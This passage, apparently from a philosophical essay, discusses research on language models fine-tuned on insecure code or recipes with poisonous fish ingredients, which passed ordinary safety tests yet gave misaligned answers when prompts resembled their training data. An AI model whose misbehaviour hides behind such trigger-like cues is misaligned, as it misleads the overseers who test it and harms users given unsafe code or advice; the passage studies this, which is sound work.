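A model could therefore pass an ordinary safety test and behave very differently when the request looked like its training data. Other cues had a similar effect. GPT-4o was trained on a set of recipes, a fifth of them for fish dishes with poisonous ingredients and the rest harmless and without fish. It never gave a misaligned answer to someone who was bored on a road trip, but it did so 8.7 per cent of the time to someone who was bored on a fishing trip. After further training on up to 10,000 harmless conversations, the models trained on insecure code looked safe on normal questions but could still misbehave when a prompt resembled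 a coding task. GPT-4.1 also misbehaved on questions with similar cues after training on the educational code, which had seemed harmless.

So bad conduct spread across subjects, from code to money and medicine, but cues from the training data could confine it. The boundary was often morally irrelevant, like the Tuesdays in Parfit's example. Whether advice is written in a Python template makes no difference to its ethics. This is good evidence that a trained system's dispositions can depend on arbitrary features of its situation, much as the access tables for fragmented beliefs would suggest.

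It is less clear that any of these models resembles the meat-eater. Much of their misbehaviour consisted of *saying* bad things, so the values they expressed changed along with their conduct, whereas the meat-eater expresses the same view in the restaurant as anywhere else. A closer comparison would use the coding template to ask a model trained on insecure code whether it is wrong to give people unsafe code without telling them. If the model answered no, its stated values would have shifted with its behaviour. If it answered yes and then wrote the unsafe code anyway, its stated judgement would have failed to guide it in the domain where it learned to misbehave.
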